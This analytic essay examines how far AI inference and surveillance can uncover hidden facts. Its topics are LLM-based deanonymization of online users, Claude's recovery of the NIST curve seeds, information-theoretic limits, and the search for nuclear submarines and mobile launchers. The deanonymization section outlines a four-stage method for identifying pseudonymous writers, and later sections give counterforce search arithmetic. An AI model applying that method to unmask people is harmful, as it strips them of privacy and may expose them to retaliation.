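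Privacy researchers have known for decades that a few facts can be enough to identify a person. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that postal code, date of birth and sex are enough to single out 87 per cent of the US population. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. In a district of 8,000 people with ages spread evenly over 80 years, there are 58,400 combinations of birth date and sex, so about 87 per cent of residents have a combination that nobody else there shares. The exact agreement is partly luck, since real districts vary in size. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues later found that knowing where a person was at four different times is enough to single out 95 per cent of the people in a set of mobile phone records.

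Netflix published its customers' film ratings, without names, for a prize competition. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov linked some of these records to public IMDb profiles, using a handful of ratings per person. Their method scored each pair of profiles by similarity and gave more weight to films that few customers had rated. Knowing that someone rated a film that one customer in 1,000 has rated gives about 10 bits of information about who they are, compared with one bit for a film that half of customers have rated.

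### Identifying people from what they write

For years these attacks had little effect on people who post online under false names, because the Netflix method needs tidy tables of ratings, and identifying someone from ordinary prose took a skilled investigator hours per person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have removed these obstacles.

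In their first experiment, the researchers took 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They had a language model strip out names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent that could search the web then tried to identify each user from what was left. It correctly identified 226 users (67 per cent), named the wrong person for 25, and mostly declined to answer for the rest. Its precision, the share of its answers that were right, was 90 per cent. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

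The agent identified 25 to 52 per cent of users in two smaller sets from the discussion site Reddit, with precision of 72 to 90 per cent. The researchers also tried it on real anonymised documents, interviews that the AI company Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing. The agent named 11 of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, and the researchers judged 9 of the names correct. They could not fully confirm this because nobody has published the true identities.

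An agent that searches the open web makes it hard to tell which part of the work the language model is doing. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second system with four separate stages:

1. Extract: a language model summarises what a person's posts reveal, such as occupation, interests and passing remarks about their life.
2. Search: the system turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the candidates whose lists are most similar.
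3. Reason: a language model compares the leading candidates in detail and picks one or none.
4. Calibrate: the system estimates how likely each match is to be right, and keeps only those above a chosen level of confidence.

They set the confidence level so that 99 per cent of the matches were correct, and measured recall, the share of people the system identified. For comparison, they adapted the Netflix method to the same tasks.

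| Task | Candidates | Recall, Netflix method | Recall, language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| Match users across Reddit film communities | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |
| Match older and newer halves of Reddit accounts | 10,000 | close to 0% | about a third |

Most of the gain on the first task came from the reasoning stage, since search alone reached only 4.4 per cent. Longer reasoning raised recall from 36 to 45 per cent at 99 per cent precision but made no difference at 90 per cent precision. It apparently increased the system's confidence in matches it could already propose. Recall fell slowly as the number of candidates grew. At 90 per cent precision, it was 68 per cent with 1,000 candidates and 55 per cent with 89,000, and the researchers' rough extrapolation to 100 million gives 27 per cent.

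The people in these tests were probably easier to identify than most. Someone who links a Hacker News account to a professional profile may never have cared about anonymity, and Lermen and colleagues say that even the edited profiles are much easier to identify than typical pseudonymous accounts. The two halves of a single Reddit account also resemble each other more than two accounts that someone has tried to keep separate. Recall is therefore likely to be lower outside the tests. The researchers expect the rate of wrong guesses to change less, because a well-calibrated system should decline to answer when it lacks evidence.

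Even so, precision depends on how many of the targets have an account to find. Let π be the share of targets who have one. Let T be the share of those whom the system matches correctly, F the share of those whom it matches wrongly, and W the share of all other targets for whom it names anyone at all. Lermen and colleagues give the formula

Precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)W).

Suppose T is 50 per cent, F is 0.5 per cent and W is 1 per cent. If every target has an account, as in the table, precision is 99 per cent. If only one target in 100 has one, precision falls to about a third. Setting a higher confidence threshold for answers would raise precision, but the system would find fewer people. Lermen and colleagues estimate that if only one target in 10,000 had an account, their system would still find 9 per cent of the findable users at 90 per cent precision. This estimate is much less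 secure than their other results because it requires W to be about one in a million, and they tested 5,000 targets without accounts, which is far too few to establish so low a rate.

Lermen and colleagues say that a skilled investigator would recognise the clues the models used, and that the models mainly made those clues cheaper to use. The lower cost makes more people worth identifying. If a writer's name is worth $20 to somebody, paying an investigator $200 to find it isn't worthwhile, but paying $4 for a model to do it is. The experiments therefore show how much can be inferred from existing text once reading it is cheap. They are weaker evidence that a superior intelligence would find identities that the best human detective could not.

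### Where the NIST seeds came from

In October 2026 an AI system recovered a fact that people had failed to find for years about elliptic curves, the equations behind many of the digital signatures that secure websites. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted a set of these curves in 2000. Each curve came with a "seed", a 160-bit number from which a fixed procedure derives part of the equation. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people suspected that it had picked them so that it could secretly break the curves' security.

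The best lead was a recollection that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had made the NIST elliptic curve seeds by scrambling a joke sentence. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes one remembered version, "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Amateurs looked for the sentence, and Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, announced a bounty for it. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of the company's Claude model without mentioning the joke. Claude solved it in under half an hour.

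Somebody had generated the seeds from the time on a computer's clock, not from a sentence, using a standard random number generator called drand48. The program took the output 20 bytes at a time and tried each batch as a seed until one gave a valid curve. The same clock reading always produces the same output, so anyone can repeat the process. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, did so with his own program. Six clock readings between May 1997 and April 1998 produce ten of the published seeds. The seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, is the 1,842nd batch after a start at 01:52:34 GMT on 16 August 1997.

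This secret was recoverable partly because there were few possibilities to search. A 160-bit number looks hopeless to guess, but two years contain only 63 million seconds, which is about 26 bits, and no published seed came later than the 7,026th batch, which adds at most 13 bits. An ordinary computer can search 39 bits. The seeds were also public and exact, so a guess could be checked against them. The chance that a wrong theory with this many possibilities would reproduce even one seed by accident is less than one in 10³⁶. If the NSA had rolled dice instead, there would have been no such short list to search, and people choose encryption keys to avoid creating one.

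The searchers lacked the right hypothesis. Programmers commonly started random number generators from the clock, and the searchers could have tested that possibility years earlier if a false memory had not misled them. Claude's advantage came more from a good guess about how programmers work than from calculation. But one success is weak evidence of how often such guesses are right, because people rarely report the puzzles that AI systems fail to solve.

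The answer also bears on whether the NSA could have planted a weakness. Valsorda calculates that the agency would have had barely 30 bits of choice, even if it had been able to choose any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 usable curves after it. A method that two cryptographers had described for planting a weakness needed 70 bits.

The recovered procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda has found no good explanation for the missing half. A bug in the original software may have rejected them at random. If the cause left no other trace in the published numbers, studying them further will not reveal it.

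### A ceiling that no reasoning can raise

Information theory makes this last point exact. Let X be the hidden fact and Y all the data an analyst has. The mutual information between them is the average amount by which the data reduce the entropy of the fact:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X | Y) is the entropy that remains, on average, after seeing the data. Now suppose the analyst works out a conclusion Z from Y, with no other access to X. The data-processing inequality is

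I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

Nothing an analyst does to the data can add information about the fact. Suppose one of 32 identical shelters holds a missile, so that 5 bits are missing. A photograph that rules out 24 shelters supplies 2 bits and leaves 3 missing. A report that gives only which half of the site to search passes on 1 bit, while a perfect report passes on 2. Even a superintelligence could get no more than 2 bits from the photograph, however long it studied it. Knowing how missile crews usually behave might narrow the choice further, but that knowledge comes from other observations, which count as part of the data Y.

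A second result, which the information theorist Robert Fano proved in the 1950s, converts missing bits into mistakes. Let M be the number of possibilities and P the probability that the analyst's best guess is wrong. Then

H(X | Y) ≤ h(P) + P log₂(M − 1),

where h(P) is the entropy of the yes-or-no question of whether the guess is wrong. The reasoning is short. To get from a guess to the truth, one must learn whether the guess is wrong, which takes h(P) bits on average. If it is wrong, one must also learn which of the other M − 1 possibilities is right, which takes at most log₂(M − 1) bits. The missing information can't be more than this total. Since h(P) is never more than 1, a simpler and slightly weaker version is P ≥ (H(X | Y) − 1) / log₂ M.

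With 32 shelters and 3 bits still missing, the simple version gives an error rate of at least 40 per cent, and the full version at least about 41 per cent. Many sources do worse than this limit. The photograph leaves eight equally likely shelters, so the best guess is wrong seven times in eight. Suppose instead that an informant has a 40 per cent chance of learning the right shelter and otherwise learns nothing. He also supplies 2 bits on average, but the analyst is still wrong 58 per cent of the time. A spy who names the right shelter 59 per cent of the time, and a random wrong one otherwise, reaches the limit exactly. No analyst can do better than this with a source that supplies 2 bits.

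These inequalities limit what anyone can learn from the data, but they do not show how close people already are to that limit. From 2000, the published seeds contained enough information to identify the clock readings, but nobody extracted it for 26 years. The inequalities also do not account for the work involved. Data can completely determine an answer that would take too much work to find, and encryption relies on this.

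It is often hard to tell whether an analyst lacks information or skill. In the Reddit film task, picking one user out of 9,781 takes 13.3 bits of information, and for nearly half the users, the two sets of posts had only one film in common. At 90 per cent precision, Lermen and colleagues identified 3 per cent of these users and 48 per cent of those with ten or more films in common, which suggests that a shortage of information limited the results. But letting the model think for longer raised recall over all users from 5.2 to 8.5 per cent on the same posts, so the model had missed usable information when it thought for less time. Nobody knows how much more a better reasoner would find.

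### Three frames of a falling apple

Some writers think that the limit on what can be inferred from existing data is usually very far above human performance. In *That Alien Message*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), an early writer on the dangers of AI, imagines a world full of Einsteins that receives pictures from another universe, one bit per second, through the flickering of stars. A new picture arrives every ten years, and by the third, the world's scientists have worked out much of the other universe's physics. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He says that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time, by the third frame, though it might still rank Newton's theory higher.

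Yudkowsky accepts that inference has a limit, because each additional bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, and a bit unrelated to a question can't help answer it. But the message in his story contains about four million bits per picture, and halving the possibilities four million times would eliminate almost all of them.

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied in 2023 that most of those bits are irrelevant. A photograph taken by a very good camera with the lens cap on contains little useful information, and the 2,001st frame of a falling apple adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. Under Newton's law, all masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side do not visibly move closer together. If each weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, their attraction would move each of them about a billionth of a metre in ten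 seconds. (titotal's own figure is about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with several billion times that force. Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, but he needed a specially built balance, heavy lead balls and a cage to keep out the wind.

The video also fits many other theories. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. To prefer Newton's explanation, the observer must suppose that an object some 10²⁵ times as massive as the apple lies out of view. Even then, the video could not show how gravity weakens with distance, because gravity changes by less than one part in a million over a two-metre fall. The evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton came from a slow drift in the orbit of Mercury and from the bending of starlight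 near the sun, observed during an eclipse. titotal illustrated the essay with pictures of an apple and grass, and revealed at the end that both were computer graphics, made by software that contained neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's.

The spaceship is an awkward example for titotal because Einstein began from a similar one. He thought that a person in a closed cabin could not tell gravity from acceleration, since everything in the cabin falls alike either way. A brilliant observer who saw two apples of different mass fall at the same rate might well start to reason the same way.

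Readers on LessWrong raised further objections. One pointed out that Newton's theory and Einstein's both predict the apple's motion, and that a mind as fluent in curved geometry as people are in flat geometry might find Einstein's at least as simple. titotal answered that general relativity looked natural to Einstein because he already knew about electromagnetism and the constant speed of light, which three pictures would not reveal. Others argued that the images hold more information, since shadows locate the light source, water drops on the apple bend light, and even a computer-generated apple shows that somebody makes pictures of apples. titotal replied that a webcam records only three broad bands of colour, too coarse to reveal the spectrum of the light.

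The sharpest exchange was about whether a few images contain enough bits to infer the laws of physics. One reader guessed that the known laws would fit into less than a kilobyte, so a few images, which contain megabytes, should be more than enough. Another objected that the laws alone do not predict a single pixel. The observer must also specify a planet, apples on it, and a camera pointing at one of them, which the objector said takes far more bits than the laws do. A reasoner looking for the shortest total description might therefore choose more complicated laws that lead to the picture more directly.

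Much of the disagreement disappears once one separates listing a hypothesis from confirming it. Listing takes only imagination and computing time, and Yudkowsky's claim, read literally, is about listing. titotal attacks a stronger claim, that the observer would give the right theory a high probability. For the data to justify that, they must be more probable under the right theory than under its rivals. If Newton's and Einstein's theories predict the same pixels, to within the webcam's precision, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. Suppose the observer initially weights each theory by its simplicity, halving the weight for every extra bit needed to write it down. If Einstein's theory takes 100 bits more than Newton's, the odds against it are 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 both before and after the video. If Einstein's theory is simpler, it starts ahead, and the video does not increase its lead.

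titotal therefore has the better of the argument about what such a video could establish. In a contest, the same difference separates thinking of an enemy's possible ruse from knowing that it is under way. But a hypothesis on the list is still useful, because it shows where to look next. An observer who had thought of general relativity would know to photograph the stars around the sun during an eclipse.

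The observer might not need a new photograph. Astronomers had recorded the unexplained drift of Mercury's orbit decades before Einstein's theory accounted for it. A real AI system would have access to such records. It would also be far less constrained than the AI in the story and could work much faster than people from the same information, as titotal agrees. Its position would often be closer to Claude's with the seeds, where the evidence was already public but nobody had tried the right idea.

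### Could an AI system have found relativity?

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed testing whether a language model trained only on what people had written by 1911 would arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Several groups have since built models with historical cut-offs. The journal *Nature* described their results, and *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026) summarises them for a Chinese newspaper.

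Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on texts from before 1900. He gave it descriptions of experiments that had puzzled physicists of the time, along with Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a closed lift. One of its answers about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 explanation. The model did not develop the idea, and most of its answers imitated the language of old physics books without solving anything.

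Another group, including the computer scientist Nick Levine, set the cut-off at 1930. Their model sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly, because misdated documents and scanning errors in historical archives had let later knowledge into the training data. Such a leak would make an apparent rediscovery worthless as evidence, and it is hard to rule out across billions of words.

Sendhil Mullainathan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his colleagues avoided the problem by using artificial data. They trained a model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity, to see whether it would find the law. It produced a different, incorrect law for each system. The simulations all followed one simple rule, so the failure was probably one of inference, and a better reasoner might have succeeded with the same data.

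In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that such failures are built into language models. He divides reasoning into deduction, which derives consequences from premises; induction, which generalises from many examples; and abduction, which invents an explanation. He thinks a modern language model could plausibly have derived general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. But Einstein had too few observations to reach those assumptions by induction. He needed abduction, which Zahavy considers language models structurally incapable of. Zahavy suggests that models with a realistic simulation of the physical world might be capable of it.

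"Structurally incapable" is a stronger conclusion than these tests support. Machina Mirabilis is tiny by current standards, with 3.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). The strongest models can't be tested this way because their training data includes Einstein's work, and there may not be enough writing from before 1911 to train an equally strong model without it. There is also contrary evidence from mathematics, where an AI system in May 2026 disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős posed 80 years earlier. Zhang reports that Mullainathan called this real conceptual progress because the system introduced some small new abstractions, although it also drew heavily on ideas already in the literature.

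Uncovering most secrets in a contest does not require a leap of this kind. An analyst already knows that a shelter may hold a missile, that a writer may be a particular engineer, or that a programmer may have used the clock. An AI system that could never have invented relativity could still test millions of such hypotheses against existing records.

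## Can surveillance find what is physically hidden?

Existing records rarely show where a submarine is now. An agent that wants to know must send something to look for it, while the other side tries to stay hidden. The best-studied search of this kind is for the submarines and trucks that carry nuclear missiles, which began in the Cold War and continues today.

A country deters a nuclear attack by being able to strike back after one. Satellites have photographed its missile silos, airfields and ports, so an attacker could aim at all of them in advance. Submarines, however, can stay submerged for months. Russia and China also carry some missiles on heavy trucks, called mobile launchers, which can scatter along the roads in a crisis. Both submarines and mobile launchers are easy to destroy once found. An attacker that located nearly all of them at the same moment and could hit them quickly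 enough might hope to escape retaliation.

### How a search works

*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) breaks the hunt for a submarine into stages. First, a sensor must come within range, which in a large ocean is mostly luck. The usual sensor is passive sonar, a set of underwater microphones that picks up sound without revealing its own position. Software must then separate the submarine's sound from the noise of waves and ships. A lower alarm threshold allows the system to detect fainter submarines but causes more false alarms. The next stage is classification, or working out whether the contact is a missile submarine or something else. Finally, the hunters must link contacts over time into a track, because a position is useful only until the submarine moves away.

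Stefanick gives an example in which ten American attack submarines hunt five missile submarines. Each missile submarine patrols a separate, known area of 600,000 square kilometres, and the five areas total 3 million square kilometres, a little less than the area of India. Each hunter detects everything within 10 kilometres and moves at 10 kilometres an hour, so it sweeps 200 square kilometres an hour. Two hunters search each area and can cover it in 1,500 hours, or about 63 days.

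If the target stays still, one complete sweep is certain to find it. A moving target may wander into water that the hunters have already searched. If T is the time for one complete sweep, the chance of having found a randomly moving target after time t is

1 − e^(−t/T).

This is 63 per cent after one sweep's worth of searching and 95 per cent after three, or about 180 days, but it never reaches 100 per cent. The example also favours the hunters, since it assumes that detection is perfect, that there are no false alarms and that nobody is hunting them.

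### Ten launchers among 100,000 objects

When targets are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real detections. Suppose 10 launchers are hidden among 100,000 trucks and similar objects, and a sensor flags 99 per cent of launchers and 1 per cent of everything else. It will flag about 10 launchers and 1,000 other objects, so a flagged object has about a 1 per cent chance of being a launcher.

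The odds that a given object is a launcher start at 1 to 9,999, so reaching even odds takes 13.3 bits of evidence. One alarm, with a likelihood ratio of 99, supplies 6.6 bits. An alarm from a second, independent sensor of the same quality supplies another 6.6, so the objects that set off both sensors are about 10 launchers and 10 false contacts.

| Sensors that must agree | Launchers flagged | False contacts | Chance that all 10 launchers are flagged |
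|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 1,000 | 90% |
| 2 | 9.8 | 10 | 82% |
| 3 | 9.7 | 0.1 | 74% |

Each added sensor removes false contacts but also loses some launchers, because it fails to identify 1 per cent of those in its view. An attacker with plenty of weapons might therefore prefer to strike every doubtful contact. That would take about 1,000 warheads with one sensor and 20 with two.

The second sensor helps this much only if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 false contacts are long, heavy trucks that look like launchers to any radar. A second radar will flag all 100, along with about 9 of the other 900, and a third will still flag the 100. However many radars the hunters add, a contact that they all flag has only about a 9 per cent chance of being a launcher. To do better, the hunters need a different kind of evidence, such as radio signals or a record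 of which garage the truck came from.

### Finding every one

An attacker that fears retaliation must find nearly all the targets. If it has a 95 per cent chance of finding each of 10 launchers, and the searches are independent, its chance of finding all 10 is 0.95¹⁰, or 60 per cent. For 100 launchers, that chance falls to 0.6 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding all 100, it would need a 99.95 per cent chance of finding each one.

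In Stefanick's example, the hunters have a 77 per cent chance of finding all five missile submarines within 180 days, but only about a 10 per cent chance of doing so within 60. There is a 28 per cent chance that they will have found only one or two by day 60. A single missed submarine can carry dozens of warheads.

Independence works against the attacker here, although it helped in sorting out false alarms. If breaking one code revealed every launcher's position, a 95 per cent chance of breaking it would be a 95 per cent chance of finding all 100. A source that exposes the whole force at once is therefore much more dangerous to the defender than a sensor that finds launchers one by one with the same success rate.

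### What American hunters achieved

*Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) argues from the Cold War record that submarines and mobile launchers can be found, which many nuclear strategists have treated as practically impossible. It points out that experts had been wrong before. In the 1950s, most analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, thought the United States could not locate Soviet air bases. By then American officers had questioned more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union, and were using what they learned to choose targets. From 1960, satellites photographed the whole of the Soviet Union.

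The evidence is strongest for submarines. At a certain depth, temperature and pressure bend sound waves back and forth so that they travel very far with little loss. The US Navy laid microphones on the seabed to exploit this, and could detect noisy Soviet submarines hundreds of miles away. Early Soviet missile submarines also had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get within range of the United States. The Navy used the microphones to locate a submarine roughly, and a quiet American submarine then followed it, sometimes for its whole patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with the submarines they were trailing.

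In the 1970s the Soviet Union introduced longer-range missiles that let its submarines stay in defended waters near home. American submarines could still detect some of these submarines as they left port. The United States also reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables on the seabed, which revealed the timing and tactics of patrols. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, later recalled that the navy could "do a body count and know exactly where they were".

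The evidence on mobile launchers is thinner. In 1985 the Reagan administration ordered an urgent programme to find them. A launcher travels with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker and guards, all of which may use radios. Satellites could locate a transmission only to within several kilometres, but Long and Green argue that years of listening could show which roads and launch sites the crews used. They acknowledge that most of the results remain secret. The official history's two pages on the subject are blacked out, and the stealthy drone meant to follow the launchers never entered service. The programme aimed to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the launchers, which would have left many able to retaliate.

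Sceptics usually cite the 1991 Gulf War. Coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 missions against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles with no confirmed launcher kills. Long and Green reply that the coalition had not mapped the hiding places beforehand, and that Scud crews used telephone lines and couriers instead of radio. They think a nuclear force could hardly work that way, because it must receive orders quickly. An intercontinental missile launcher is also more than twice as heavy as a Scud launcher, so it can use fewer roads.

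Those roads matter because a sighting goes out of date. After 10 minutes, a launcher driving at 30 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within 5 kilometres of where it was seen, and after 40 minutes, anywhere within 20 kilometres. Over that time, the area to bomb grows from about 80 square kilometres to about 1,260 if the launcher can drive in any direction, but if it must stay on one road, the stretch to bomb grows only from 10 kilometres to 40. An attacker who knows the road network may therefore need far fewer warheads.

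The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press go further than Long and Green. They argue that accurate missiles have made hardened silos vulnerable and that better sensors are now eroding concealment as well. Their best-known attack plan, published in 2006, largely avoids the search for mobile launchers. According to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the plan assumed that Russia was at low alert and aimed 2,890 warheads at fixed targets, including the garages where the launchers were parked. Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would ever have worked. Their evidence shows that a patient, well-funded search can find many things that experts think cannot be found, but it does not show that a search can find all of them at once.

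### Are the oceans becoming transparent?

The American successes against submarines depended on noisy targets. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain that advantage, because Russian and Chinese submarines have become much quieter. He cites the 2009 collision of a British and a French missile submarine in the Atlantic as a sign of how hard modern submarines are to hear. He also quotes a Chinese naval study, which estimated that a sonar towed by an American ship would detect a slow submarine at 1 to 6 kilometres and a fast one at up to 49 kilometres.

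Other writers expect new sensors to make up for the silence. *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), from the Australian National University, warned that the task of countering detection "may be insuperable" for missile submarines. The engineer David Stupples has suggested, according to Asia Times, that the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s. The sensors under discussion look for several effects:

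- A steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, detectably at about 1 kilometre. The distortion falls with the cube of distance, so a sensor that worked at 6 kilometres, as some people claim for new quantum devices, would have to be 216 times as sensitive.
- A moving submarine disturbs the water, and radar satellites may be able to see the waves this makes at the surface. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, put these waves at 10 to 20 centimetres for a shallow, fast submarine. At 5 knots and a depth of 100 metres, a submarine makes no detectable waves.
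- A laser on a satellite can shine into the sea and pick up the reflection from a hull, but not through thick cloud. Clouds cover 50 to 80 per cent of the sky over the Taiwan Strait on average.

In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only one application, using AI to process passive sonar, improves detection, and that the improvement is incremental. He considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. In Stefanick's example, if better processing extended the hunters' detection range by half, a complete sweep would still take 42 days, down from 63.

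*China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, by Graham and Singer, describes a five-layer network of sensors that China is building across the western Pacific, from the seabed to space. Chinese articles claim that such a system could cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5 per cent. Analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, object that this would need many connected layers of sensors and presumably a great deal of data on how each target sounds. Even if each of eight American missile submarines had only a 5 per cent chance of surviving, wherever it patrolled, the chance of destroying all eight would be only 66 per cent.

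Such a network may do more to protect missile submarines than to threaten them. Sensors are easiest to install, power and repair close to home, where Chinese and Russian missile submarines patrol. An American submarine that enters these waters to hunt them risks being found itself. If the defender's sensors are twice as likely per day to find the hunter as the hunter is to find its target, the hunter will be found first two times in three. If five such hunts are independent, the chance that all five hunters find their targets first is (1/3)⁵, or 0.4 per cent.

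American missile submarines rely on distance instead, with tens of millions of square kilometres to hide in, far from any Chinese or Russian base. Stefanick therefore expects protection to improve faster than the means of attack for all three countries over the next 20 years. His case is persuasive if, as he assumes, the two sides' technology improves at a similar pace.

### Which limits would intelligence relieve?

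A search can fail for several reasons, and better reasoning helps with some much more than others.

| Limit | Example | What would relieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | A recording contains a submarine's sound, but nobody has recognised it | Better reasoning and more computing |
| Physics | A slow, deep submarine makes no measurable waves at the surface | A closer sensor, or a different signal |
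| Coverage | No sensor was within range | More sensors |
| Time | The launcher has moved since the last photograph | More frequent observation, or faster weapons |

A superintelligence should do very well against the first limit. For example, it could combine raw data from many sensors before deciding whether anything is there. If each of N looks at the same target contains independent noise, averaging them reduces the noise by a factor of √N, so 100 looks can reveal a signal a tenth as strong as one look can. Averaging looks at a moving submarine takes a great deal of computing, because the analyst must try many possible paths. The sensors must also send far more data than a short contact report would contain, over underwater links that carry little.

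Analysis can also reduce the area that has to be searched. In Stefanick's example, a complete sweep would take 63 days, but only 16 if an analyst could infer from past patrols which quarter of the area the submarine was using. Past patrols would not reveal this if the captain chose the route at random.

Beyond some point, more reasoning does not help. Stefanick cites a theoretical result that, for a given set of sensors, a tracking program can lose its target even with unlimited computing power if false alarms are too dense. Published AI systems for sonar do worse as the signal gets fainter relative to the noise. Better analysis may recover some of this loss, but by the data-processing inequality, no analysis can recover information that noise has destroyed.

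Hunters may also lack the right examples to learn from because, as Fetter and Sankaran point out, countries may not practise all their countermeasures in peacetime. A classifier that works on launchers in exercises could therefore fail in a war, with little time to correct it before the missiles are launched.

### Could cheap sensors change the answer?

Surveillance coverage is expensive, and most assessments assume that it will remain so. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. The saving would come from automating engineering, management and paperwork, and the argument does not assume better robots. A country with a large lead in AI could then fill space with radar and laser satellites and the sea with underwater drones faster than its rival could build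 more submarines or launchers.

The accounts Pimpale cites do not quite support a tenfold fall in costs. At two American rocket companies, research and administration make up 49 to 69 per cent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free and production costs stayed the same, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Pimpale replies that production costs also include engineers' wages and components whose prices mostly reflect testing and design. Mass production supports his forecast better. Fetter and Sankaran report that an Iridium communications satellite cost about $50 million to build in the 1990s, while one of SpaceX's far more capable Starlink satellites costs about $250,000.

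Radar satellites that watch for mobile launchers are a good test of the argument. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied a system of large satellites costing about $1 billion each. Keeping a given area in view 75 per cent of the time at a resolution of 1 metre would have taken 88 of them. Small radar satellites now cost $5 million to $10 million, but each surveys only about a hundredth as much ground. Matching the capacity of the large system would take about 8,800 small ones and cost $44 billion to $88 billion. A tenfold saving would reduce that to between $4 billion and $9 billion. A system of 8,800 satellites is plausible, since SpaceX already had more than 5,800 Starlink satellites working in April 2024.

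Pimpale is probably right that money will stop being the main obstacle to covering roads, but surveillance must also recognise a launcher when it sees one. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile that would travel in what looked like an ordinary articulated lorry. No photograph from above could have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of others on Soviet roads, so the likelihood ratio would have been 1. The solution would be to watch the garage and follow every lorry that leaves it, with almost no gaps in coverage, because a lorry that enters a tunnel with three others may be any of the four that come out.

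The argument is weaker for submarines. If a slow, deep submarine raises no detectable waves, adding radar satellites will not help find it. Pimpale relies on lasers here, and writes that some can detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather. But seawater weakens light exponentially. Suppose clear water removes half the light every 25 metres. Light travelling to a hull at 100 metres and back would halve 8 times, leaving 1 part in 256. At 200 metres it would halve 16 times, leaving 1 part in 65,536. A satellite that could only just detect a hull at 100 metres would therefore need 256 times the power to detect one at 200.

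More satellites would not help under cloud, since the cloud blocks all of them. After a day of cloud, a submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 180,000 square kilometres.

Pimpale accepts that satellites would give only occasional sightings and that drones would have to do the tracking. Stefanick has worked out what this would take in the open ocean. A small drone cannot follow a submarine for months, so it must hand over to another nearby. If drones can signal to each other over 10 kilometres, a patrol area of 10 million square kilometres needs one drone in every 10-by-10-kilometre square, or 100,000 drones, plus more in transit or under repair. At an illustrative $10 million each, the 100,000 would cost $1 trillion, and a tenfold saving would reduce this to $100 billion.

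A superpower might be able to afford that, but halving the drones' signalling range quadruples the number needed. Stefanick considers 10 kilometres a high estimate, because a signal that loud would probably alert the submarine. At a safer 2 kilometres, the same area would need 2.5 million drones. Automated engineering can make each drone cheaper, but it is much harder to make the signals carry far without the submarine hearing them.

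A superintelligence might find a signal that nobody has thought to measure. It would have to confirm the signal at sea, in different seasons and waters, and then build the sensors. Pimpale recognises that the speed of experiments eventually limits research, and estimates that a country with a sufficient lead would need two to five years to prepare a disarming strike. A rival that noticed these preparations could send more submarines to sea. It could also plan to launch its missiles at the first warning of an attack, which would raise the risk of accidental war.

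An attacker would do better to strike in peacetime, before its rival suspects anything, because mobile launchers are then mostly in their garages and only a few missile submarines may be at sea. If three are at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding each, it has an 86 per cent chance of finding all three. Once the rival disperses 100 launchers and sends seven more submarines to sea, the chance of finding all 110 is about 0.4 per cent, even if the chance of finding each is still 95 per cent. To have its best chance of finding everything, the attacker therefore has to hide its own preparations.

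## What do stolen secrets reveal, and why are well-informed states still surprised?

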